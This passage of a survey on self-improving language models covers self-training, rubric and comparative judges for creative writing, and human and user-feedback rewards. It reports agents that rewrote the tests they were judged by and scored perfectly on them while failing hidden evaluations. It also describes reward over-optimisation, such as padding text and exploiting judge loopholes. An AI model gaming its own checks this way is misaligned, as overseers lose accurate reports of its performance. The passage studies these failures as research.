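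With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the probability of the top answer rises from 36% to 52%. Once an answer has more than half the probability, picking the most likely word at each step always produces it.

Huang and colleagues prove that two kinds of training reach this sharpened state, given enough samples and a network able to represent the result. One trains on the best of $N$ samples, and the other uses reinforcement learning. They also prove that the number of samples has to grow roughly in line with

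$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)|x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable answer to question $x$. If that answer has a probability of 1% for every question, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100, and finding it with 95% certainty takes about 300 samples per question. For long texts, the most probable exact wording may be so rare that no amount of sampling will find it. Huang and colleagues show that it can be enough to find an answer that is nearly as probable, and that deliberate exploration can get around the limit for some kinds of model.

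This doesn't prove that the most probable answer is correct. If a model has learned a common misconception, sharpening will make it repeat it more reliably. In the paper's tests, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, on the most probable of 50 samples raised its accuracy by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school mathematics. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best version saved during each run.

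The score can also be misleading. With GPT-3.5, choosing the most probable answer favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning, and accuracy on school mathematics fell. Across the models, 50 samples almost always included at least one correct answer, so a better judge could have picked a correct one much more often.

### Does self-training stop after two or three rounds?

In 2023, sceptics argued that self-training only makes a model's existing outputs more likely, so it should stop helping after two or three rounds. The most direct test supports them. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own accepted answers to school mathematics questions. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. With a cruder judging method, it was nearly gone after one round. The 7B and 14B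 models improved by more than the gap in the first round because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

The models' answers also became less varied. From round to round, a model's chance of getting a question right at least once rose if it made only a few attempts, but fell if it made many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge fails to recognise rare correct answers, so training removes them and the model settles on a wrong answer to some questions.

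But SECToR ran for 22 rounds, so a limit of two or three isn't a general law. Each round of SECToR adds longer sums, which give the model something new to work out, and it has a dependable way to check them, whereas Song and colleagues used the same kind of question and the same judge each round. A consistent judge has little left to remove after its first pass. Self-judgement also isn't the only possible cause of a stop after three rounds, since Wolf and colleagues found that gains tailed off at about that point even when a separate gold model judged each round's new answers.

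Self-Rewarding training can't settle the question, since it ended after two self-judged rounds and was still improving.

Longer runs can leave a system worse than when it started. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests used to judge it. This changes code and not the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about training, but it does show what happens when a system controls the tests it is judged by.

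Guo and colleagues tried seven models on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's programs had perfect self-scores in all five games but lost every point in Pong and scored nothing in Seaquest. The hidden games behaved slightly differently from what the models could observe, for example by sometimes repeating the previous command. This difference explains part of the failure, but not why programs got worse from one round to the next under the same hidden conditions. One program for Breakout reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-scores stayed near perfect throughout.

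Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any rule that accepts or rejects changes using only the evidence the system can see. Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmless changes it rejects and $\beta$ the share of harmful ones it accepts. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

Here $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probability distributions of the visible evidence after a harmless and a harmful change, and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the two kinds of change look almost alike, with a TV of 0.1, the error rates must add up to at least 90%, compared with 100% for a coin toss. Asking a model to judge more carefully can't bring the total below this limit without new evidence.

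The proposed remedy, SEAL, plays the old and new programs in hidden test games and keeps the old one if the new one is clearly worse. The model learns only whether its change passed. All six models tested this way on Breakout had higher final scores than without protection, and Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Telling the models the hidden scores never helped on average and usually made things worse, probably because the scores became a new target.

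The need for an outside test is less certain than Guo and colleagues suggest. In a small comparison that gave every method the same number of attempts, the average Breakout score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the system used only its own tests but could return to an earlier version, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the improvement in that comparison came from being able to undo a bad change. In a larger comparison without equal attempts, SEAL beat the self-tested version for all five models that completed both, sometimes by a wide margin.

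### What an exact checker changes

An exact checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. With one, all the accepted answers in the invented example would be correct from the first round, and training could continue as long as there were new questions that the model sometimes got right. AlphaGo Zero improved for 40 days in this way, with the rules of Go deciding every game. Vedder remarks that reinforcement learning now takes up most of the computation for training language models. That isn't a measurement of its gains, but it also suggests that they don't run out after a few rounds.

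In self-play for language models, the model writes the questions as well as the answers, and the supply of suitable questions becomes the bottleneck. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such training works only if each round produces data that this particular model can learn from. Easy questions teach it nothing new, and questions far beyond its ability are no more useful than noise. Some systems therefore reward the question-writer for questions that the model answers correctly about half the time.

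The group-relative advantage gives a simple reason for that target. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each question. At a success rate of 50%, all eight have the same result less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% of the time at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%. A question provides no training signal when all eight results are the same, so a model that has mastered its own questions learns almost nothing from more of them.

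Liu and colleagues measured the learnable information in self-made data on three kinds of coding task and found that it varied widely from round to round. Being able to check answers exactly therefore doesn't guarantee useful questions. They conclude that self-play needs outside information and that the model should be able to choose what to look for. The model would also need more capacity as self-play continues, through a larger network or more time to reason, or it would stop finding anything new it can learn.

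Recent methods such as VeriFree, NOVER and RLPR train a model without a program that checks its answers. They reward the model's reasoning according to how probable it makes the correct answer. This extends training to questions where the same answer can take many forms, which a program can't easily compare. The methods still depend on outside information, because someone has to supply a correct answer to every question. An essay has no single correct text whose probability the reasoning could raise, so that information isn't available.

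## Can machine judges supply a score for open-ended writing?

Even without a correct essay for comparison, a developer can have a language model score each draft against a rubric and use the combined scores as the reward.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Rubrics come from education, where they turn a teacher's overall impression into marks that another teacher could reproduce. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rubrics used with language models by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement, while an analytic rubric produces separate marks for qualities such as structure and tone. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, which suit a requirement like "mentions the price" better than a quality like wit.

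Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, have a language model write a new analytic rubric for every request:

1. The model lists 15 to 20 qualities that a good response should have. At least half must be specific to the request.
2. It merges the qualities that overlap and drops the minor ones, which leaves five to eight.
3. For each remaining quality, it describes five to eight levels of performance, from clear failure to full success. Each level covers two marks, so a quality with six levels has a maximum of 12.

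A judge model then reads a finished text and gives it a mark $s_k$ for each quality $k$. The reward is the total divided by the highest possible total:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}$$

The number of levels therefore sets the weights. A quality with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, even if nobody decided that it matters more. Merging overlapping qualities is important for a similar reason. If "clarity" and "readability" both stay on the list, the writer earns the same marks twice. The writer also earns no marks for any quality that isn't on the list.

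During training, the writer produces eight texts for each request, and the judge scores each one. The group-relative advantage makes the above-average texts more likely and the others less likely. If the software can't read the judge's score, the text gets a reward of 0.4. This leaves a small loophole, because a text that deserves less than 0.4 would get a higher reward if it confused the judge into giving an unreadable score.

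The larger risk is that the list is incomplete. For example, a prompt might ask for an essay about the closing of a small town's only cinema. Draft A explains in four tidy paragraphs that streaming grew, ticket sales fell, and the town lost jobs and a meeting place. Draft B follows the projectionist through the last evening. It argues that the cinema was the only room in town where people who disliked each other laughed at the same moment, and it barely mentions streaming.

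| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers causes and effects | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Has a clear structure | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Uses concrete detail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Is correct and fluent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward | | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Draft A scores higher because no criterion covers the idea that makes Draft B worth reading. If these are the only two drafts in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap between their scores, so training makes the writer less likely to produce anything in Draft B, including its best sentence.

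A fifth criterion, for telling readers something they hadn't thought of, could reverse the result. If it made up 20% of the total, and Draft A scored 0.2 on it and Draft B 0.9, Draft B would win by 0.78 to 0.71. But someone has to think of that criterion, and the judge has to be able to recognise a new idea.

### Judges that compare two drafts

A model can learn little from a judge that gives almost every draft 8 out of 10. A comparative judge only has to decide which of two drafts is better. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built one for stories. It takes character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next part and two versions of that part. It writes an analysis of both versions, covering qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then picks one.

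According to the paper's main text, professional screenwriters chose the better version in more than 4,000 pairs but gave no reasons, so Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate them. Language models often favour a text because it comes first or second, so the researchers showed Gemini each pair in both orders. They kept about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini picked the screenwriter's choice both times.

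The judge learned to imitate these analyses. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others that several language models had labelled unanimously. The reward was +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. An appendix describes the training labels as machine annotations before it mentions human judgements, so it isn't clear how much the judge's choices reflect screenwriters' preferences.

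The test labels came from screenwriters. On 500 pairs, the judge agreed with them 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model of the same size, which gives a score without reasons, agreed with them 54.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, derive what such accuracy is worth. If a program draws two drafts and keeps the one the judge prefers, the expected gain in quality over a single draft is

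$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\,\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in true quality between the drafts and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. For drafts that differ by 0.2, a judge that is right 68.3% of the time gives a gain of 0.037, and one that is right 54.1% of the time gives 0.008. The gains in training may be smaller, since Li and colleagues chose test pairs that differed clearly in qualities such as dialogue and pacing. Two drafts by the same model are often more alike and harder to rank.

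Training also needs a number for each draft, but a comparison gives only a winner. Li and colleagues took their solution from *Writing-Zero*, a 2025 paper by Ruipeng Jia and colleagues. The system picks one draft from the group at random as a reference. Every other draft gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not.

With eight drafts, this takes only seven comparisons, and the reference improves as the writer does. The drawback is that a random reference may not separate the drafts well. If it is the worst draft, for example, all the others get +1, and the scores don't show which of them is best. Writing-Zero also still depends on human judgements. Motwani and colleagues point out that its comparative judge needs a set of human preferences and a teacher model.

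Li and colleagues used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family of language models. The model had already trained on a large collection of stories and learned to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Human annotators then compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
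| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Part of the lead in the second row comes from another change, which gives extra weight during training to high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence successes. When both versions used this weighting, the one trained with the comparative judge still won 62.7% of comparisons. People chose the winners in the table, so the gain over the starting model can't be mere agreement with the training judge.

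### Writer-R1: a rubric for every request

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, with the help of the larger Qwen3-32B. The larger model expanded 6,000 writing requests into 19,000 and wrote a rubric for each. For 15,000 of the requests, it also wrote five responses and scored them against the rubric, and the researchers trained the smaller models to imitate the best one. They used the remaining 4,000 or so requests for reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

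The writing model receives the rubric along with the request, both in training and in use. A separate small model, RubricGen-4B, writes the rubric for each new request, so a user only has to supply the request.

The main test was WritingBench, a set of 1,000 requests that range from academic papers to advertising. Its standard judge is a critic model that is also built on Qwen. The scores for the 4B model show what each stage of training contributed:

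| Training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Imitation with rubrics written in three steps | 0.816 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning (Writer-R1) | 0.863 |

In Writer-R1, reinforcement learning added 0.047, about a quarter of the total gain of 0.182. The rest came from imitating a model eight times as large and from having a good rubric to follow. The method is therefore mainly a way to train a small model using a larger one, and only partly self-improvement.

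A rubric can improve a model's writing even without training the model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it revised its drafts up to four times using marks on RubricGen-4B's criteria. This gain was larger than the one Writer-R1 got from reinforcement learning.

The 8B model improved from 0.713 to 0.871. The gains were smaller on a second test, HelloBench, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge. There, the 4B model improved from 0.641 to 0.700 and the 8B model from 0.682 to 0.733.

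Because Qwen models wrote the rubrics, gave the rewards and marked the main test, some of the WritingBench gain could be agreement with the tastes of one family of models. Zhao and colleagues checked this by having other judges mark the WritingBench responses. Four human experts also marked them, without knowing which model had written which text. The results for the 4B model were:

| Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
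|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench critic, built on Qwen | 0.681 | 0.863 | 0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.523 | 0.721 | 0.198 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.521 | 0.720 | 0.199 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.479 | 0.598 | 0.119 |
| Four human experts | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.162 |

The experts' ratings showed nearly as large a gain as the related critic's, so most of the improvement is visible to people. However, the experts compared the finished writer with the untrained one and with other specialised writing models, not with the version from just before reinforcement learning, so there is no human evidence that this stage helped. The critic also rated the 4B writer above its teacher, Qwen3-32B, and slightly above the much larger Kimi-K2, but the experts didn't score texts by either model.

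The experts also had to use the benchmark's criteria and marking scale. If those criteria omit a quality, as the cinema rubric omitted originality, the experts' marks may not reflect it.

### Rubric Curriculum RL: one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues tested self-improvement more strictly, using no stronger model and no human preferences in training. Qwen3-4B wrote the stories, and a frozen copy of the same model judged them. The outside help was 13 handwritten criteria for good stories and a set of existing short stories, from which the starting model produced 200 writing prompts.

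For each prompt, the writer produces eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps, the system adds another, such as plot, character or dialogue, with originality last. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally, so with five criteria, each older one counts for 12.5%.

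Comparing stories on each criterion separately gives clearer information than comparing them as a whole. Suppose a judge compares whole stories, and one criterion makes up a share $\alpha$ of its verdict. Motwani and colleagues show that, for closely matched stories, the verdict carries about $\alpha^2$ as much information about that criterion as a comparison on the criterion alone. With 13 equally important criteria, this is about 1/169. But separate comparisons require many verdicts. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts per prompt.

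The team adds criteria over time to avoid over-optimisation. When it trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Switching the emphasis every 100 steps is meant to get the early benefit of each criterion before overall quality declines.

The test judges were unrelated to Qwen. On FictionBench, a set of story prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 73.9% of the time. On a second benchmark, Creative Writing v3, the trained model won 69.3% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. But when Claude marked each text separately, it gave the trained model slightly lower marks than the starting model, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100, so marks and comparisons from the same judge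 can disagree.

Three professionals with creative writing experience then each compared 500 pairs of stories, in random order and without knowing which model had written which story. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a small model can write better stories after training on its own comparisons, as long as people tell it what to compare.

Each pair of annotators agreed 77% to 85% of the time. The stories were different from those in Li and colleagues' test, but the annotators' agreement rate suggests that a judge with 68.3% agreement is closer to the practical limit than it appears.

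The starting model was a weak writer with a lot of room to improve. Training raised its win rate on FictionBench against Qwen3-14B, a larger model without this training, from 1.8% to 27.9%, so it still lost most of the time. The method also seems to work for stronger writers. When the team trained Qwen3-14B in the same way, it beat its original version 75.2% of the time, the highest rate among the Qwen models tested.

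### Which part of the method helps?

Motwani and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed or added. The table gives each version's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start, marks | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with criteria dropped at random | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| All criteria from the start, comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
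| Criteria added over time, marks | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Criteria added over time, comparisons (full method) | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| Full method plus a penalty for straying from the starting model | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Most of the improvement came from switching from marks to comparisons. Adding criteria over time did not improve a judge that gave marks, and added only four points and one point for a judge that made comparisons. A FictionBench test uses 40 pairs of stories, so its standard error is about seven points, and a gain of four could easily be due to chance.

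The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much on FictionBench, where models with three different random orders won between 74% and 81% of comparisons. But on Creative Writing v3, the same three models won between 51% and 72%. Because results vary so much between runs and benchmarks, small differences in the table are weak evidence of which version is best.

Comparisons mattered less in medicine. Motwani and colleagues applied the method to HealthBench, a test of health advice, using 13 medical criteria. The full method raised the score by 14.6%, and a version that used marks instead of comparisons raised it by 13.4%. A judge can fairly consistently mark whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but it has no fixed standard for whether a story has emotional force.

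The penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard against over-optimisation, removed nearly all the improvement on FictionBench. This model apparently had to move further than the penalty allowed to write noticeably better stories.

### Longer texts

A judge with a list of criteria may favour long texts, because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion. On HelloBench, the average length of Writer-R1's texts rose by 23% for the 4B model and 18% for the 8B model. On tasks that ask the model to continue a text, the 4B model's responses grew from 1,993 words to 3,756 while their score rose from 0.616 to 0.714.

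But length alone doesn't explain the scores. In dialogue tasks, the 4B model's responses became 18% shorter and still scored higher. SuperWriter-7B, another writing model, averaged 9,498 words per response but scored below the untrained Qwen3-4B. Measuring how much of Writer-R1's gain comes from the extra words would require comparing texts of equal length.

Benchmarks can control for length in several ways:

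- Creative Writing v3 cuts texts to 4,000 characters before comparing them. The model from Rubric Curriculum RL won 59% to 69% of those comparisons, depending on the judge.
- The LechMazur benchmark requires stories of 600 to 800 words. The model's score rose from 77.0 to 80.9, but training with marks on a fixed rubric reached 80.3, almost as high.
- In the human test, Motwani and colleagues checked whether the trained model won more often when its stories were longer, and found no significant effect.

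These controls make the test fairer, but they don't stop a model from learning to pad its texts during training. Motwani and colleagues limited padding by capping stories at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. LongWriter-Zero, an earlier writing model, was trained with a separate reward for length. Human experts gave it 0.684 on WritingBench, below both Writer-R1 models, but the models differ in too many ways to tell whether the length reward helped.

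### Stock phrases

In one of the untrained Qwen3-4B's stories, a diplomat in a market feels "a flicker of something—perhaps admiration, or perhaps a warning." The sentence is harmless in one story but would become tiresome if something similar appeared in every story. A judge that is given only the drafts for one prompt can't detect repetition across prompts. In a comparative system, a phrase that appears in all eight drafts also doesn't lower the reward for any of them, because only differences between drafts affect the reward.

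Motwani and colleagues measured how often word sequences recur in each model's stories. The starting model had a repetition score of 11.51. Training on scores from a fixed rubric raised it to 13.58, while Rubric Curriculum RL lowered it to 7.52, about a third below the starting model's score. The measure counts repetition of any kind, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the remaining phrases are original.

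Training on a fixed rubric also produced some stories with stray symbols or words from other languages. In one, a string of punctuation marks interrupts the opening sentence where it should say how long a reporter had been covering small-town oddities. A person would spot this at once, but the reward didn't prevent it.

### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike. One sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy ended at 73% of its starting level with marks on a fixed rubric, compared with 93% with Rubric Curriculum RL. When the team kept the comparisons but used all the criteria from the start, entropy had already fallen to 83% within 300 steps. This is the clearest evidence that adding criteria over time helps, apart from any benefit of the comparisons.

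Loss of variety is a problem for training as well as for readers. The expected gain from choosing between two drafts is the difference in their quality multiplied by the judge's advantage over guessing. If the judge is right 70% of the time and drafts differ by 0.2 on average, choosing the preferred draft gains 0.04. If the average difference falls to 0.05, the gain shrinks to 0.01, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

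An obvious remedy is to reward variety directly. Motwani and colleagues tried a bonus for drafts whose internal representation in the model was unlike those of the other drafts. They also tried adding a second bonus for drafts that helped the model predict the others, meant to favour useful structure over oddity alone.

| Training | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | LechMazur score |
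|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Curriculum RL | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| With the variety bonus | 60.0% | 48.9% | 82.2 |
| With both bonuses | 66.0% | 51.1% | 82.3 |

Motwani and colleagues write that the bonuses sometimes bring strong gains, especially when combined, but the table shows a small rise on one benchmark and large falls in both win rates. The table also doesn't show whether the stories became more varied. Entropy wouldn't show this either, because a model can vary its words while telling the same story every time. A direct test would be to give readers ten stories by the same model and ask how many felt different.

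### Have readers confirmed continued improvement?

The longest sustained gain in these experiments comes from Rubric Curriculum RL. Averaged over five training runs, its win rate on FictionBench kept rising and reached about 75% by step 1,300, while the win rate from training with marks on a fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%. Rubric Curriculum RL both replaces marks with comparisons and changes the criteria, so this result doesn't show which difference kept the improvement going.

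GPT-5.2 judged every point on that curve, but people judged only the final model. The human result could have been the same even if readers had stopped noticing any improvement at step 400 and the later stories had only gained features that machine judges tend to like. The training reward can't show whether this happened, because a story's reward is its share of wins within its own group, so the average is always one half regardless of the stories' quality.

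The human tests of Writer-R1 and of the model in *Rewarding Creativity* also compared finished models with earlier ones or with rivals. Each model went through a single stage of reinforcement learning, and no improved model then judged another round of training. So readers have confirmed that training with machine judges can improve prose, but none of these studies shows that readers see further improvement with each round.

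Such a test would be practical. If readers prefer a later version 55% of the time, 400 pairs are enough to put the result two standard errors above an even split. The three annotators for Rubric Curriculum RL made 1,500 judgements in total. With one reader per pair, that would have been enough for 400-pair comparisons of the model at step 100 with step 500, step 500 with step 900, and step 900 with step 1,300.

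## Can human readers supply the score instead?

Human readers can help train a model as well as test the finished one. They are an essay's real environment because their reaction is the result it produces. A program can't compute that reaction exactly, but it can collect reactions and learn to predict them.

### From choices to a reward

The reward models used in RLHF learn from people's choices between two texts. Each text gets a number, $r$, and training adjusts the numbers until they fit the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

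$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Readers should choose each of two texts with equal rewards half the time. If they choose text A over text B 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward for A is about 0.85 higher than B's. The trained network can then score drafts that nobody has read.

The formula treats every choice as a noisy measurement of quality on one shared scale. If groups of raters have different tastes, the resulting scores are a compromise that depends on how many comparisons each group supplied.

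### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) measured how far two such groups differ. They asked writers trained in US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, and gave language models the same instructions. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

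In a second test, the researchers first trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. The study gives its main results as odds ratios, which convert to these percentages:

| Readers who chose the model's excerpt | MFA-trained | General |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted model | 29% | 51% |
| Better writing, model trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
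| Closer to the author's style, model trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

The groups disagreed about which prompted text was better written. If a developer pooled their choices, the model's prose would win as long as MFA-trained readers made less than about a quarter of the comparisons.

The general readers also disagreed with one another. On the quality of prompted text, their agreement score was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. Two general readers would pick the same excerpt only slightly more than half the time, while two trained readers would do so about three-quarters of the time. A reward model can learn more from each trained reader's choice, but agreement doesn't make their taste more correct. They may have learned it in similar programmes, and they had written the human excerpts, although none judged their own.

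Trained readers tended to reject text that a detection program identified as machine-written, while general readers didn't mind it. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal after the model's training to the loss of giveaways such as clichés. But the stylistic features they measured explained only 16.4% of the link between detection and the trained readers' dislike, so most of what put those readers off is still unidentified.

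*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) uses the majority vote on each pair and finds a similar pattern. Experts preferred the human text to the prompted model's in 82.7% of pairs. Training the models on an author's books shrank the gap between experts and general readers from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The remaining gap was not significant, but there were only 90 pairs per group, and the larger set of individual judgements still showed a difference in how strongly the groups preferred the model.

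The prompted models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and 450-word excerpts are weak evidence about whole books. Still, training on finished books changed the experts' judgment without anyone rating the model's drafts.

### A reward learned from expert texts

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) turn expert writing into a reward. They argue that a reward model trained on non-expert ratings can't reliably recognise writing that is too good for those raters to judge. Experts have already published a large amount of work, and using it requires no new ratings.

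In their first experiment, they removed a section, such as the introduction, from a well-written research paper and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. Ordinary machine judges then compared the replacement with the original. When asked simply which was better, the judges chose the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the writing model and the judge. When the judges scored both versions with a rubric that a model had written for that section, the model's version won every time. Training on either kind of judgment would have moved the writing model further from the experts.

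The proposed method, RL-XAR, learns a better rubric:

1. A language model follows a general instruction to write a rubric for the missing section, without seeing the original.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score both the expert's section and the model's.
3. Another model sees the scores and the judge's short explanations, and rewrites the general instruction to make the expert's lead larger.
4. After several revisions, the system keeps the instruction that works best on papers it didn't use for the revisions.

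The early rubrics were checklists of everything important in the paper, so a model gained points for summarising the whole paper in its introduction, and the human author lost points for leaving details to later sections. The learned rubrics reward writers for including only what belongs in the section.

On the held-out papers, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The drop in the model's score made up three-quarters of the combined change, so the rubric mainly became better at detecting the model's faults.

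The method assumes that the expert's text is better. For research papers, a language model chose the "expert" examples by rating their writing, so the assumption partly depends on the kind of judge the method is meant to correct. The assumption has a stronger basis for the stories, which came from authors who had won Nobel or Pulitzer prizes. The Wikipedia examples came from articles that human editors had marked as good. In those two cases, people judged the writing years before training began.

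Even if a model's text is better than the expert's, the system will still look for a reason to prefer the expert's. It could then reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. The optimiser has instructions to avoid superficial clues, but it may not follow them.

### Did the writing improve?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B as the writer, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They learned one set of rubrics, trained the writer on it, and then learned a second set aimed at the remaining faults. After training the writer on both sets, they learned a third set for testing only. A different judge, GPT-5.6, gave the test scores, which are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

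| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round of training raised scores on the rubrics it used but lowered them on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. Adding the second set corrected this over-optimisation.

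The paper ranks each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained model ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, 9.6 to 9.4. The two tie on the third set of rubrics, the only one the model never trained on. That comparison may be unfair to the trained model, though, because those rubrics target its faults.

The results varied between kinds of writing. On stories, one round of training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, the highest of any model tested, but the test used the same kind of rubrics as the training. On Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge used in training was too weak for this task.

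The researchers also compared texts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers, and in 19 of 20 on stories. Chance is unlikely to explain results this lopsided, but they had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also didn't report a human comparison with the expert originals or with stronger models, so the study can't show that human ratings of the trained model would be as high as its rubric scores.

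Training made the model's sentences too long, a fault the rubrics did not detect. The human stories averaged 17 words per sentence, while the model averaged 13 before training and 27 after. Adding a reward for staying close to the human pattern lowered its average to 20 without changing the rubric score.

Li and colleagues say standard reinforcement learning is enough for superhuman writing once the reward is right, but their loop stops when the system can no longer find a gap between the model and the experts. The model can score higher than the human text on the rubrics, as the 11.3 shows, but the examples only teach the system what brings a writer up to expert level. Nobody has shown that a text scoring above 10 is better than the original.

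### What people and agents each contribute

In this method, people supply examples of good writing, and language models write the rubrics, produce the drafts and score them. Another experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch* tests how much human direction an AI agent needs when the goal is open-ended. The agent had to create a difficult but valid test for AI research agents and revise it over ten rounds.

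An agent built tests of whether a model could judge if an author's reply to a peer reviewer settled the reviewer's criticism. When a person described the goal in one sentence, the agent's own model scored 84.4 out of 100 on the resulting test. With a detailed specification and selected source material, the agent produced a much harder test, on which the model scored 43.5. A machine judge checked that both tests were valid. An agent given no direction chose its own topic and produced a test on which the model scored 90, but that was a single run on a different subject.

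The agents could write, run and revise the tests by themselves, but they needed people to specify what was worth testing and to choose good material. The researchers expect this to change as models improve.

### Learning from people who use the system

Published books can't show how readers react to a model's new drafts, but a deployed chatbot constantly gets such reactions from people using it for their own purposes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used one of the simplest reactions, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply.

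Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the probability of one, then combined this prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
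| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts reflects feedback from users who had no part in training. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 19%, but the larger one is well established.

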